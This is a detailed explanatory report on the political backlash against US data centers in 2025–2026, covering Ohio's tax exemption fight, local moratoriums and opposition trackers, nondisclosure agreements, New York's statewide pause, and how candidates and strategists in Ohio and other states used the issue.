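Ohio's legislature voted in 2025 to end the sales tax exemption for new data centers, but Governor DeWine vetoed the measure. On 27 May 2026, hours after Signal Ohio's statewide news service reported the exemption's true cost, DeWine told the Tax Credit Authority to stop considering new exemption requests while a joint legislative committee studied the industry. The authority approved the Cologix exemption five days later because the request was already under way. DeWine's office said the pause was "not a data center ban".

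The pause does not affect existing contracts. Amazon, Meta and Google account for roughly three-quarters of data center development in Ohio, according to Cleveland.com, and can keep claiming their exemptions until at least 2055, 2056 and 2058. Most legislators did not know about these contracts until they began rewriting the rules in June.

The joint committee held more than 18 hours of hearings and proposed its changes in House Bill 646. The bill would have halved the sales tax exemption for new projects, with better terms for projects that built their own power plants or used old industrial land. It would also have limited local property tax abatements to 50%, created a separate class of electricity rates for data centers and regulated their water use. Legislative leaders dropped the vote on 10 June. House Speaker Matt Huffman, a Republican, said members of his party wanted to abolish the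 exemption rather than reduce it, according to Signal Akron. "We don't think we should be granting tax exemptions to multi-billion dollar corporations," he said, as quoted in The VW Independent's *Lawmakers fail to reach data center deal* (2026).

The pause was still in force in late November (Donaldson, 2026, *Data center action is one question facing Ohio lawmakers*). Huffman was now calling House Bill 646 "a good bill" (The VW Independent, 2026, *Lame duck data center legislation?*). A rival bill from a Republican and a Democrat in the state Senate would end new exemptions from October 2027. At its first hearing, Republican senator George Lang said that one data center in Butler County would pay far more in upfront fees than would be lost in sales tax over a decade, and that the state "doesn't need the money" (The Columbus Focal, 2026, *Bipartisan Ohio Bill Aims to End Data Center Tax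 Break*). The bill's Republican sponsor, Louis Blessing, wanted to spend the money on schools.

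## Local opposition: protests, blocked projects and moratoriums

While Ohio's legislators argued over tax breaks, officials in hundreds of towns and counties across the country were pausing or banning data centers. By August 2026, Heatmap Pro had counted more than 530 counties and municipalities with a restriction or ban, NationofChange reported. Its count early in the year was just over 60, according to Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash*.

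### How the disputes multiplied

Most national figures on local opposition come from two trackers. Heatmap Pro counts projects that companies canceled after residents objected. Data Center Watch, run by political risk analyst Miquel Vila at the research company 10a Labs, counts projects that opponents blocked or delayed and adds up their announced value. The table combines figures from Gizmodo (2026), Fortune (2026) and Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026).

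| Period | Canceled (Heatmap Pro) | Blocked or delayed (Data Center Watch) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | – |
| 2024 | 6 | – |
| 2025 | 25 | 48 projects, $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | More than 20 | 75 projects, $130 billion |

Of the 25 cancellations in 2025, 21 came in the second half of the year. Data Center Watch considers the first quarter of 2026 roughly equal to all of 2025. It recorded 56% more projects that quarter, but their total value was 17% lower, so the average project's value fell from about $3.3 billion to $1.7 billion. Opponents may have begun to fight smaller projects, or the tracker may have become better at finding them.

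Organized opposition groups also multiplied. Data Center Watch's first report found 142 in 24 states. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) put the number at 396 by the end of 2025 and 833 three months later, in every state but one. Fortune still gave 188 in May, which was probably out of date. Vila told Rogelberg that companies were moving from established markets such as Northern Virginia into rural areas with little experience of large data centers, where public meetings became more heated. In some places, residents organized because of a rumor, before any company had filed a plan.

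Some of this growth must reflect the larger number of proposals. Opponents also stopped only a small share of projects. The 25 canceled in 2025 were less than 1% of the roughly 3,000 that companies had planned or in progress by August 2026. The canceled projects would have drawn at least 4.7 gigawatts, while the research company BloombergNEF expects US data centers to need 106 gigawatts by 2035. S&P Global's *Data center opposition gains momentum as power demand spikes* (2026) also reported that many projects were still advancing.

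### What the trackers count

The dollar totals can overstate how much investment was lost. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* covered two years, and $46 billion of that total was for delayed projects, which might still open. Adding up successive reports may also count a project twice, once when opponents delay it and again when they block it. If a company abandons one town and builds in the next county, only the town loses the investment, not the country.

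It is often hard to tell whether residents caused a cancellation. Rogelberg writes that the developer Natelli Investments withdrew plans for a 250-megawatt campus in Wake County, North Carolina. Residents had protested and signed petitions, but the company blamed a zoning rule change that delayed construction. Officials may have changed the rules because of the protests, or the company may have had other reasons to withdraw. Shortages of grid capacity also stop projects, and a company may find it convenient to let people believe protests were the cause.

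Gutierrez (2026) used stricter criteria in *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers*, a study for the climate consulting firm Carbon Direct. A project had to be at least 100 megawatts or explicitly for AI, and public documents had to show that opposition directly caused its failure or delay. Gutierrez found 46 such projects in 20 states between January 2024 and mid-May 2026, almost a quarter of them in Virginia. Developers withdrew 20 of them before a formal vote, and officials formally refused permission for only seven, so a count of official refusals would miss most of the opponents' victories.

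Even this study has errors. Its outcome categories add up to 47 projects, not 46. It also reports six cancellations in 2024, 25 in 2025 and more than 20 in early 2026, for a total of at least 52. The first two figures match Heatmap Pro's, so Gutierrez probably mixed two lists. The projects are worth more than $170 billion according to the summary, but $137 billion to $172 billion according to the body of the report. Fourteen of the "canceled" projects had only stalled.

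Counts of local restrictions can give a six-month pause the same weight as a permanent ban. The National League of Cities, which represents local governments, found only three permanent bans for its tracker, in Indiana, California and Missouri, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). That list omits Peculiar, Missouri, where the board approved a rezoning for a data center 6–0 and six months later voted unanimously to remove data centers from the uses its zoning code allows.

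Restrictions are also common in places that no developer has approached. CRE Daily's *Fourteen States Debate Data Center Bans Amid Local Pushback* reported close to 50 local bans in Michigan alone, covering an area the size of Rhode Island, and noted that some places with moratoriums attract little interest from the industry. Heatmap Pro's 530 are only about 1.4% of the almost 39,000 county, city and township governments in the US, but *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that most states had at least one local pause by early August.

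In Ohio, around 18 municipalities had adopted or were considering moratoriums by February, according to WYSU (2026). Many wanted time to write rules. Hamilton Township, for example, had almost no zoning requirements for data centers. Lordstown was one of the first Ohio communities to impose a ban. Mark McGrail, a council member there, said a data center was "a really complicated business" compared with a warehouse. In Ashville and Commercial Point, two villages south of Columbus, opponents campaigned for referendums, and the Ashville dispute reached the Ohio Supreme Court, Columbia Gorge News reported.

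### Indianapolis: a project that residents stopped

In 2025, Deep Meadow Ventures asked Indianapolis to rezone 468 acres of farmland in Franklin Township, on the city's southeast side, for a $1 billion data center campus. The real applicant was Google, whose name stayed secret for nearly six months, according to Gutierrez. Michael-Paul Hart, the Republican who represented the area on the City-County Council, had signed a nondisclosure agreement and could not tell his constituents. He said he signed it to be included in the conversation, The Indiana Citizen reported.

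Neighbors formed Protect Franklin Township, fearing that the campus would strain the water supply, raise electricity bills and bring few permanent jobs. On 26 June a hearing examiner recommended approval over their objections. A resident's public records request then uncovered planning documents in which the developer had written "If the Google team is OK with it", and WFYI's *Previously unnamed company behind proposed Indy data center named in new documents* (2025) made Google's name public on 1 July. According to the documents, the campus could need up to 3 million gallons of water on a peak day and would have 200 to 350 permanent jobs once fully open.

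The city's development commission sided with Google in August. Two days later Andrew Filler, who organized the group, told supporters that Google still needed the council to approve the rezoning and a 40-year tax exemption for its equipment (Filler (2025), in *Halt the Proposed Data Center Land Development in Franklin Township*). Hart lined up 17 councilors, including himself, to oppose the project, enough to defeat it. Mirror Indy (2025) reported that 11 of them were Democrats.

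That number overstates the councilors' opposition to data centers themselves. Many said they trusted the judgment of the member whose district was affected. Several complained about secrecy, and some Republicans resented a new development organization, chaired by the Democratic mayor, that they believed was lobbying the council for Google. Two of the Republicans said they would consider a data center in their own districts, according to Mirror Indy (2025).

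On 22 September, minutes before the council was due to vote, Google's lawyer announced that the company was withdrawing its proposal, and hundreds of people cheered. Filler remained cautious because Google could apply again in three months (WFYI's *Google backs down from proposed data center after months of community pushback* (2025)). Gutierrez points out that a formal refusal would have forced the company to wait a year. Google was also building a data center elsewhere in Indiana, in Fort Wayne.

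### Saline Township: a project that went ahead

Residents of Saline Township, a farming community of 2,277 people in Michigan, also won over their elected board, but the data center went ahead. Developer Related Digital wanted to rezone 575 acres of farmland for a $7 billion site that OpenAI and Oracle would use. In September 2025 the board voted 4 to 1 against the rezoning. The company sued two days later, according to The Livingston Post's *Data center developer takes a small Michigan farming community to court*. Planet Detroit (2025) reported that the developer and the landowners accused the township of "exclusionary zoning", meaning that its rules unlawfully excluded a legitimate use of land.

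The board met privately for more than two hours with its lawyers and the planning commission, then reopened the meeting and approved a settlement. Only the township supervisor, James Marion, voted against it (The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response*). Marion said most of the township opposed the data center, but the rest of the board gave way to the threat of losing in court.

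Under the settlement, Related Digital would pay $4 million to preserve farmland, $2 million into a community fund and $8 million for local fire services. The total is about 0.2% of the project's announced cost. The company also accepted a noise limit and agreed not to expand the site, according to Michigan Public (2025).

Kathryn Haushalter, who lives 256 yards from the site, asked a court to reopen the case, arguing that the board had agreed to the deal "in secret". The township replied that the board had voted in public and that its records appeared to show otherwise because of a clerical error, Planet Detroit (2025) reported. The Saline Post's account of the meeting supports the township on the vote, but residents had no chance to follow the negotiations. A judge denied Haushalter's request, and she and other residents filed a separate complaint in January 2026, according to Planet Detroit.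 By May, construction had begun and Fortune put the cost at $16 billion.

The two outcomes seem to have differed for legal more than political reasons. Residents opposed both projects, and a majority of elected officials sided with them. But Google chose to look for another site, while Related Digital sued a township that probably could not afford a long case.

### Nondisclosure agreements

Agreements like the one Hart signed are normal in the industry. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, and a colleague found them in at least 25 of 31 Virginia data center projects, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). The same investigation found at least 54 NDAs that elected officials in Louisiana had signed since early 2024, though some concerned other kinds of projects.

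One set covered a $3.6 billion campus that the company Applied Digital is building near Boyce, a Louisiana town of about 1,000 people. Officials began signing in December 2024 under code names such as "Project Lightning". At least five state senators signed, as did every member of the public board that negotiated the deal. The board approved the project in April 2026 after little public discussion, and the state announced it in May. Residents could question officials at a town hall in June, but by then it was too late to stop construction. They booed when they learned that the company would not release its environmental study.

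Applied Digital's chief executive, Wes Cummins, admitted that a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) "just feels sneaky to people". He said the company needs NDAs mainly because its shares trade publicly, and an official who knew about a new campus could break insider trading rules without realizing it. Louisiana's economic development secretary, Susan Bourgeois, argued that companies would not share their plans without NDAs. These are reasonable grounds for keeping a company's name secret early in the talks, but they don't explain why an environmental study should stay secret once the state has announced the project.

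West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, attracted a $10 billion data center without NDAs and put the water, power and land agreements on its website. This removed secrecy as one of the main objections, but residents still worry about water, noise and tax breaks. Gutierrez found complaints about secrecy in all seven projects the study examined closely and called them the dominant argument against data centers. That is too strong, since Gutierrez picked the seven cases and also reports that concerns about resources, particularly water, came up in nearly all 46. In one of the seven, in Monroe County, Georgia, residents were angry about an NDA that turned out to involve another project and that the county had refused to sign.

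A similar dispute arose in Mount Orab, an Ohio village east of Cincinnati. About 275 people came to a council meeting in January 2026 to ask what a company called DB STU planned for a site of more than 1,000 acres, but NDAs prevented officials from answering, The Brown County Press reported. A week later, a councilman who had since withdrawn from his NDA introduced measures to restrict development there (The Brown County Press). The Village of Mount Orab (2026) defended the agreements as standard practice that lets both sides evaluate a project in private before they commit. Hunterbrook's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* then used corporate filings to link DB STU to Meta.

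The local state representative, Adam Bird, responded with a bill to ban local officials from signing such nondisclosure agreements (NDAs). Ohio legislators were considering it in the spring, and Michigan, Oklahoma and Kentucky had similar bills. In August, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, barred the agencies he oversees from signing NDAs for data center projects.

### New York's moratorium

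On 4 June 2026, New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on state permits for data centers with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more, by 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order with a higher threshold of 50 megawatts. She had neither signed nor vetoed the bill by early September (Hughes (2026), in *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*).

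The order tells the state's environmental department to stop processing discretionary permits for building or expanding large data centers, unless an application was already complete. Another agency must meanwhile study their effects on energy, water, air, noise and disadvantaged communities. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) lists several limits:

- It does not affect permits from local governments.
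- Companies can still obtain routine state permits that involve no official discretion.
- Data centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt.

Hochul's office said the pause would last up to a year, but the order sets no such limit, according to Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The order stays in force until the agency finishes the environmental study, so the pause could last well over a year.

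The higher threshold probably makes little difference to the total demand the pause covers. The bill's sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, counted 28 large data centers waiting for a grid connection, with a combined demand of 9,682 megawatts (New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*). They average about 346 megawatts, far above either threshold. Smaller projects can also cause intense local disputes. In Orangetown, north of New York City, DataBank wanted to add 15 megawatts to its site. The company's lawyer said the order did not apply, but after months of protest the town's planning board voted unanimously to demand a fuller environmental review (Rockland County Business Journal, 2026).

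### Bills in other states

Data Center Watch counted 14 states where legislators proposed statewide moratoriums in the first quarter of 2026. The sponsors came from both parties. New York was the first state to impose one, and none of the other proposals had taken effect by mid-July.

| State | Proposed halt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | Construction, until November 2027 | Passed by the legislature, vetoed by the governor |
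| Oklahoma | New construction, until November 2029 | Failed |
| Georgia | City and county permits, until March 2027 | Not in force by mid-July |
| New Hampshire | Construction, for one year | Not in force by mid-July |
| Vermont | AI data centers, until July 2030 | Not in force by mid-July |
| Pennsylvania | Sites above 25 megawatts, for three years | Not in force by mid-July |

In April, Maine looked likely to become the first state with a moratorium, according to Axios' *These states don't want data centers in their backyards* (2026), but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill. Aton reported in August that governors and state legislators were generally reluctant to follow New York, although on 3 August Texas announced a pause pending a state audit (Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*, 2026). State officials have more reason to hesitate than a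 town council does, because a statewide halt gives up the investment altogether, while a town that refuses a data center avoids the noise and may lose little if the site goes to a neighbor.

### The claim that outsiders are behind it

Some supporters of data centers argue that the opposition is not really local. Power the Future, a group that campaigns for fossil fuels, points to the foundations that fund environmental organizations. Some members of Congress have cited a think tank's report as evidence of foreign influence. Kevin O'Leary, who is backing a $100 billion data center project in Utah, has claimed that national groups receive money from Chinese entities to make data centers look unpopular. Experts told Rogelberg that the opposition is organic and that there is little evidence of Chinese interference.

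The claim about national organizations is partly true. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the civil rights group NAACP have backed a coalition of 500 groups that opposes unrestricted construction. Such organizations have staff, lawyers and donors, and can give local groups advice and publicity. But a donation to Greenpeace does not show that Greenpeace started a dispute in Indiana. Critics would need evidence that outside money reached local groups before residents began to organize, or that the groups would have collapsed without it.

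Data Center Watch's records suggest that national groups mostly joined an existing movement. Its first report attributed opposition mainly to local concerns, such as noise and property values, and only later reports describe national organizations becoming more involved. In Franklin Township, a resident who filed a records request and a Republican councilor were responsible for much of the opposition. South Carolina Republicans, who control the state government, have sponsored a bill to restrict tax breaks for data centers. A campaign by liberal environmental donors would be unlikely to produce such a bill.

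Polls also make it unlikely that foreign activity is the main cause of the opposition, though they are weaker evidence and can't rule out some foreign activity. In polls such as the National Security Institute's, both parties lean against local data centers, and opposition that broad is hard to buy. But people of any party can pick up a belief from an organized campaign without knowing who paid for it, and foreign accounts could spread existing complaints online without giving money to anyone.

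### Strength of feeling and missing places

Protests and petitions show how much people care about data centers better than polls do, because they take more effort than telling a pollster that you "strongly oppose" them. More than 700 residents signed a petition for a ban in the town of Oneonta, New York, according to NationofChange. Local elections are even better evidence. In Warrenton, Virginia, the council approved an Amazon data center by 4–3 in February 2023. Voters removed all four of its supporters in November 2024, and the new council reversed the decision, as Gutierrez reports. Other issues may have contributed, but the data center very likely mattered.

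A Senate race is a harder test for local opposition, because most voters in a state live far from any proposed site and senators don't issue the permits. Fortune (2026) reported that only 8% of the opponents in Milltown Partners' June poll live near a data center. In another survey, one in five Americans had heard nothing about data centers and did not know where the nearest one was (America Is All In, 2026). The people who fill council meetings are therefore a small and unusually committed part of the opposition that polls measure.

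Trackers also find disputes through news reports, meeting records and activists' websites, so they over-represent places where people fought and record little about approvals that drew no objections. Communities without a local newspaper or an organized group may be missing even if many residents are unhappy. A referendum, like those opponents sought in Ashville and Commercial Point, would also count the quieter residents who vote, but only where the dispute was serious enough to reach the ballot.

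This bias complicates Gutierrez's conclusion that poorer communities and communities of color are almost absent from the record of successful opposition. Gutierrez compared neighborhoods within three miles of each site with the rest of the country. Only 4 of the 46 sites were in areas in the top fifth for share of people of color, and only 2 were in the top fifth for low-income residents. If the sites were typical of the country, one might expect about nine in each group. But the study did not compare them with places where companies built without trouble. Poorer communities may lose more of these disputes, or developers may propose fewer large campuses near them.

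## How candidates used the issue, in Ohio and elsewhere

Data centers became an issue in statewide campaigns in 2025 as part of an argument about electricity bills. In Virginia, the Democrat Abigail Spanberger won the governorship after promising to make data centers pay their share of power costs. In New Jersey, Mikie Sherrill, also a Democrat, won after promising to freeze utility rates. In Georgia, two Democrats unseated Republicans on the commission that regulates electricity prices. Democrats did well in most places that November, so it is hard to tell how many votes power bills changed. *‘Pitchfork Populism’ Over Data Centers Rattles Ohio’s U.S. Senate Race* (Gearino, 2026) reports that the subject had still barely come up among Ohio's Senate candidates that year.

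### The candidates' records in Ohio

Husted recruited data centers throughout his time as lieutenant governor, from January 2019 to January 2025. A month after he took office, Google said it would spend $600 million on a New Albany site, its first large data center in the state, and Husted said Ohio was becoming "the tech capital of the Midwest". He later promoted a $7.8 billion investment by Amazon and another $2.3 billion from Google, as Sivaraman reports in *Ohio U.S. Senate candidates offer contrasting visions for data centers*.

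Brown's record was much shorter but also friendly to data centers. As a senator in 2010, he secured $2.8 million for a research center near Dayton to develop water cooling for large data centers. In 2015 he welcomed Amazon's cloud computing business to New Albany. He was still cautious in early June 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported then that he was unaware of a drive to put a data center ban on Ohio's ballot. He said only that investors, not households, should pay for the electricity. Later that month he called for Ohio to end its tax break.

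Construction unions help explain the caution. Dorsey Hager, who leads the regional council of union builders in central Ohio, estimates that data centers provide at least 40% of their work hours. The Ohio Building and Construction Trades Council endorsed Brown in March, before he attacked the industry. But Signal Ohio reported that the Cleveland council backed Husted and that ACT Ohio, the trades' statewide political organization, was neutral in July. David Niven, a University of Cincinnati political scientist who once wrote speeches for a Democratic governor, told the outlet that the unions had lost influence and that attacking data centers was a political winner.

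### Brown's three advertisements

Brown's first data center advertisement began running in the week before 14 July (Cama, 2026, *Data centers heat up Ohio Senate race*). In a clip broadcast by WOSU (2026), the narrator calls Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and accuses him of cutting "sweetheart tax deals" and speeding up approvals while residents' electricity bills soared. Brown had released two more advertisements by 20 July (Parks, 2026, *Sherrod Brown aims to court anti-data center voters*). In two of the three he attacked Husted over tax breaks, and in the other he promised to make data centers pay the full cost of their electricity.

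The NRSC's figure of more than 6,000 rating points for the three advertisements means that people saw them about 60 times on average. Heavy television watchers saw them far more often, and some people never did. By late August Brown had spent $2.4 million on broadcast advertisements about data centers, according to the *2026 Ad Messaging Snapshot* (2026) from AdImpact, a company that tracks political advertising. He was the biggest spender on the subject that AdImpact found, ahead of a group supporting the Democratic candidate for governor of Wisconsin, which had spent $926,000.

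Brown's central claim, that Husted helped bring many data centers to Ohio, is accurate, as WCPO found when it checked the advertisements. Brown went further in an interview, calling Husted the "point man" for 230 or 240 new data centers. That number is too high, because it is close to the state's total, and Amazon and Meta had secured tax breaks for Ohio sites before Husted became lieutenant governor.

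MPR News reported that Brown's supporters accused Husted of giving companies more than $2.5 billion in tax breaks, a claim that is partly fair. The sales tax exemption cost the state and local governments about $2.7 billion over 2024 and 2025, but nearly three-quarters of that came in 2025, after Husted had left for the US Senate. Amazon, Meta and Google also signed their long-term contracts before he became lieutenant governor. Husted bears some responsibility because he supported the exemption and recruited companies that used it, but he did not make the largest deals.

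Brown's supporters also said that Husted had caused electric bills to rise "by thousands of dollars". PolitiFact checked a related post by Brown and found that residential electricity costs in Ohio rose by $702 from 2019 to June 2026, which makes sense only as a yearly amount per household. If the rise was steady, a household paid about $2,500 more in total over those seven years. "Thousands" is therefore defensible for the increase from all causes, but PolitiFact's experts named natural gas as a cause, along with data centers and PJM's auctions.

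The part that data centers caused is much smaller. For a household that uses 1,000 kWh a month and has no protection from auction prices, the market monitor's estimates put it at roughly $200 in added capacity charges between June 2025, when the price jumped, and Election Day. Data centers also raised other parts of the bill, but none of the price studies suggests a total in the thousands.

The accusation that Husted sped up approvals is the vaguest of the claims, because local officials decide on land use. An advertisement by Marcy Kaptur, a Democratic member of Congress from Toledo, has a similar problem. In it, she said her Republican opponent, Derek Merrin, had "signed off on $2B more for data centers". Signal Ohio traced a version of this claim to Merrin's vote for the 2017 state budget, which slightly relaxed the investment requirement for the exemption, among dozens of other provisions.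 Merrin can hardly have known that companies would build so much.

### Husted's reply

Husted introduced the Ratepayer Protection Act one day after Brown's advertisement came out. The bill would require state utility regulators to consider standards that make the largest power users cover their costs, according to The Times Leader's *Data centers front and center in Ohio Senate race* (2026), but regulators could reject the standards. A House committee passed a companion bill unanimously. Several experts told Sivaraman that federal legislation would do little to lower bills, since states and regional grid operators have most of the control over them. Joshua Basseches, who teaches energy policy at Case Western Reserve University, expected legal fights between states and the federal government if the bill became law.

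On other questions, Husted said that local governments and residents should decide. Brown said nearly the same on 11 July, when he called approval "a local decision with everyone knowing what is at stake". Both men also wanted technology companies to pay for their own power, which posed little threat to the industry because Microsoft and a major data center lobbying group also support that policy.

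Husted also changed his position on taxes. In late July he said that Ohio should stop awarding the exemption he had once backed, and that data center companies had "earned that backlash" by failing to explain or share the benefits (Donaldson, 2026, *Ohio’s U.S. Senate candidates recalibrate their stances on data centers*). But in the same month he told a conservative podcast that everyone "connected to a wire" uses data centers, so "we are the problem".

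"It's not really a shift," he told Spectrum News, arguing that he had always made the companies pay local property taxes. That defense is weak because towns set the property tax breaks, and New Albany waives most or all of the tax on its data centers' buildings.

Republicans also correctly pointed out that Brown had supported Amazon's project in 2015, which undercuts any suggestion that he had always opposed the industry. But his one news release was minor compared with Husted's six years of recruiting. Few voters may have heard the Republican reply. Husted ran no advertisements about data centers through the summer, and by the end of October Republicans had still spent nothing on such advertisements in Ohio, while Democrats had spent nearly $28 million, according to Otterbein and Thompson (2026), in *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war*.

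Neither candidate backed a moratorium, although 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary one in a Bowling Green State University poll that Sivaraman cites. According to the Times Leader, their real disagreement was over who was responsible for existing projects and whether Ohio should keep paying to attract more. Conserve Ohio, a volunteer group collecting signatures for a moratorium on the 2027 ballot, was unhappy with both men. Austin Baurichter, one of its volunteers, compared their promises to handing an umbrella to someone drowning in a flood. Baurichter estimated that about 65% of the group's members were conservatives or Trump voters, and said that opponents of data centers would have to choose the "lesser of two evils" in November.

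### The race for governor

Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican candidate for governor of Ohio, repeatedly called the data center boom "a good thing" in 2025. In August 2026 he said he would halt new projects until legislators required data centers to offer nearby residents free electricity. At a private town hall that month, he said his view had changed quite a bit since spring 2025.

Amy Acton, the Democrat, had announced a conditional moratorium the month before. She would keep data centers out unless they met requirements on costs, union labor, transparency, the environment and community benefits. The Libertarian candidate, Don Kissick, wanted a moratorium without such conditions.

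Ramaswamy's halt could have lasted longer than Acton's, even though his conditions are simpler. Companies could try to meet Acton's requirements themselves, but only legislators could end Ramaswamy's halt, and in June they had failed to agree on a much milder bill. Free electricity would help only people who live near a site, and other Ohio households would still pay the higher capacity prices that data centers cause across PJM.

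Governors have more reason than senators to make detailed promises, because states control the sales tax exemption and regulate utilities. Nationally, candidates for governor and their supporters spent about $32 million from January to August on advertisements that mentioned data centers, compared with $8 million in House races and $5.3 million in Senate races, according to MPR News. The subject was unusually prominent in Ohio's Senate race.

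### Reversals in other states

Many of the candidates who criticized data centers in summer 2026 had recently praised them. The table lists some of the clearest cases, based on Elliott's *The GOP'S Data Center Panic* (2026); Bedayn, Levy and Bauer's *Trump oblivious to voter fury about data centers* (2026); and Otterbein and Thompson.

| Candidate | Office sought | Earlier position | Position in August 2026 |
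|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Abbott (R) | Governor of Texas | Called Texas "the epicenter of AI development" in November 2025 | Paused projects for an audit and promised to end a tax exemption |
| Josh Shapiro (D) | Governor of Pennsylvania | Said in 2025 that the state was "all in on AI" | Ended fast-track approval and imposed new rules |
| Stacy Garrity (R) | Governor of Pennsylvania | Said in January that the state should welcome more data centers | Backed a temporary moratorium |
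| Tom Tiffany (R) | Governor of Wisconsin | Called data centers "exciting new technology" in January | Called for repeal of the state's tax incentive |
| Mike Rogers (R) | Senator for Michigan | Supported building data centers | Called for a one-year moratorium |
| Byron Donalds (R) | Governor of Florida | Mocked opponents and said no bans were coming | Promised to "protect" Florida from data centers |

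Abbott changed his position while his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, was calling Texas the "wild west of data centers". Trump said the change was a mistake. In Pennsylvania the roles were reversed, and Garrity, the Republican, accused Shapiro, the Democrat, of "rolling out the red carpet" for developers. Axios reported in *GOP issues stark warning to AI companies* (2026) that Shapiro signed his order on 18 August, the date on the NRSC's memo.

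Tiffany called his Democratic opponent "Data Center David Crowley" in a Wisconsin advertisement that included a clip of Crowley saying the state could become a global hub for AI. Crowley replied that Tiffany had voted in December for the SPEED Act, a bill to speed up AI construction projects. Both attacks were accurate, and neither candidate supported a moratorium.

Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate nominee in Michigan, was harder to accuse of coming to the issue late. In a May debate, he called AI a "tsunami" that needs regulation as strict as a public utility's. *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (Keith, 2026) reports that he called for state and federal moratoriums days before winning his August primary, and that he held a rally in front of the Saline Township site. Rogers endorsed a moratorium two weeks after the primary, which removed the clearest difference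 between the two candidates.

In Wyoming, Chuck Gray won the Republican primary for an open House seat after promising to "stop data centers" and calling for a federal ban. His victory doesn't show that he won because of that promise. In Michigan, Perry Johnson ran ads calling for an outright moratorium and lost the Republican primary for governor.

These disputes divide politicians more by what they did in office than by party. Husted, Abbott and Shapiro had all courted the industry, and all three faced attacks from opponents who had not been in a position to do so. In Nevada, the Democrat Aaron Ford attacked the Republican governor, Joe Lombardo, by linking him to Trump's praise for data centers. Republicans had more to lose where they governed, as in Ohio and Texas, but a Democratic governor could also have the problem the NRSC warned about.

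The memo probably had little to do with most of the reversals. Newsweek's *Republicans Turn on Data Centers After GOP Warns of Election Risk* (2026) presented the burst of Republican criticism as a response to the memo, and Rogers did announce his moratorium that week. But Abbott had ordered his pause on 3 August, and Husted had introduced his bill in July. Donalds had spent more than $2 million on his advertisement before Florida's primary.

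### What strategists told each party

Tony Fabrizio, Trump's longtime pollster, sent Republican candidates a two-page guide on 14 September. He warned that unqualified support for building more data centers was "a losing position", as Isenstadt (2026) reported in *Scoop*, and that opponents would clip any such statement for an advertisement. He recommended saying three things, in this order:

- Voters are right to worry about utility bills, the power grid and water.
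- The candidate will not support a project that makes families subsidize it or harms the surrounding community.
- Projects should go ahead only if companies supply their own power and protect ratepayers and local water.

Fabrizio believed the order mattered because it makes voters' concerns the standard for approval rather than something to set aside. He also told candidates to make clear that the conditions are enforceable. The White House's ratepayer protection pledge is not enforceable because it is voluntary.

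Fabrizio's advice also conflicts with the NRSC's message test, which relied on the threat of losing to China. He warned candidates not to lead with China or jobs, though Trump regularly led with both. On the day Fabrizio sent the guide, Trump called the complaints about data centers "all a hoax".

Fabrizio's polling found that 61% of registered voters would allow construction with conditions and 28% would prohibit data centers. Without conditions, 65% opposed more construction and 24% supported it. Conditions also raised support in other polls, but Fabrizio's choice between conditions and a ban left out a temporary pause, which was popular in several surveys. His question therefore gives little idea of how his script would do against an opponent like El-Sayed.

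Climate Power's August memo to Democrats recommended similar policies, but its main message, Axios reported, was that Trump and Republicans had given data centers "a blank check" to raise bills, pollute the air and drain water supplies. The group asked Democrats to unite around three principles: technology companies pay their own way, data centers run on clean energy, and communities get a "real say" and full information about water and power use. It left open whether Democrats should propose a temporary moratorium or settle for enforceable rules.

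Both strategists wanted companies to pay and local communities to be protected, and their main policy difference was clean energy. Candidates following the two scripts would have been hard to tell apart on household bills, so Climate Power used the president to draw the contrast. "Trump owns the party's position," it wrote. Jesse Lee, a senior adviser to the group, argued that Republicans would act as an "army for data centers" if they kept control of Congress. Brown could draw the contrast more directly by pointing to what Husted himself had done.

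Michael Franz, who helps run the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that studies political advertising, told NPR that both parties can use the issue to talk about the cost of living. He said Democrats can also raise environmental concerns, and Republicans can run against big corporations.

### The industry's campaign

The industry began advertising months before the NRSC asked it to improve its image. A group called Oregon Connects registered as a nonprofit days before Oregon's legislature voted in March to pause a tax incentive. Nearly identical 30-second spots then appeared in at least six other states, according to OPB's *Pro-data center industry group behind ad campaign in Oregon, six other states* (2026). A narrator promises good jobs and a better energy future over scenes of a family cooking and a nurse at work. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's largest trade group,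 ran the national campaign under the name America Connects. Heatmap reported that the campaign's videos had millions of views and that some were evidently made with AI, which the intended audience often distrusts.

The Republican operative who had complained to Axios about the NRSC's fundraising also harshly criticized this style of advertising, saying the companies' communications teams "don't know how to fight" because they are used to "fluffy ads" and the business press. The operative thought the winning message was that nobody should break ground on a data center that takes resources from the community. That message is close to Fabrizio's advice, and it would require the industry to accept limits instead of listing benefits.

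Build American AI, the nonprofit that announced its campaign on 31 August, moved partly in this direction. It said that new data centers must benefit communities first, and it praised Abbott's approach of making companies pay for what they consume. The group planned to spend its money on advertising, research and local organizing. It also created a super PAC called Building the Future to support state and federal candidates who share its agenda and oppose those who don't, Axios reported. It would focus for now on issues, not particular races, and planned to expand as state legislatures wrote bills for their 2027 sessions. It therefore seems to have been aiming mainly at next year's legislators, which would explain why it did not help Husted.

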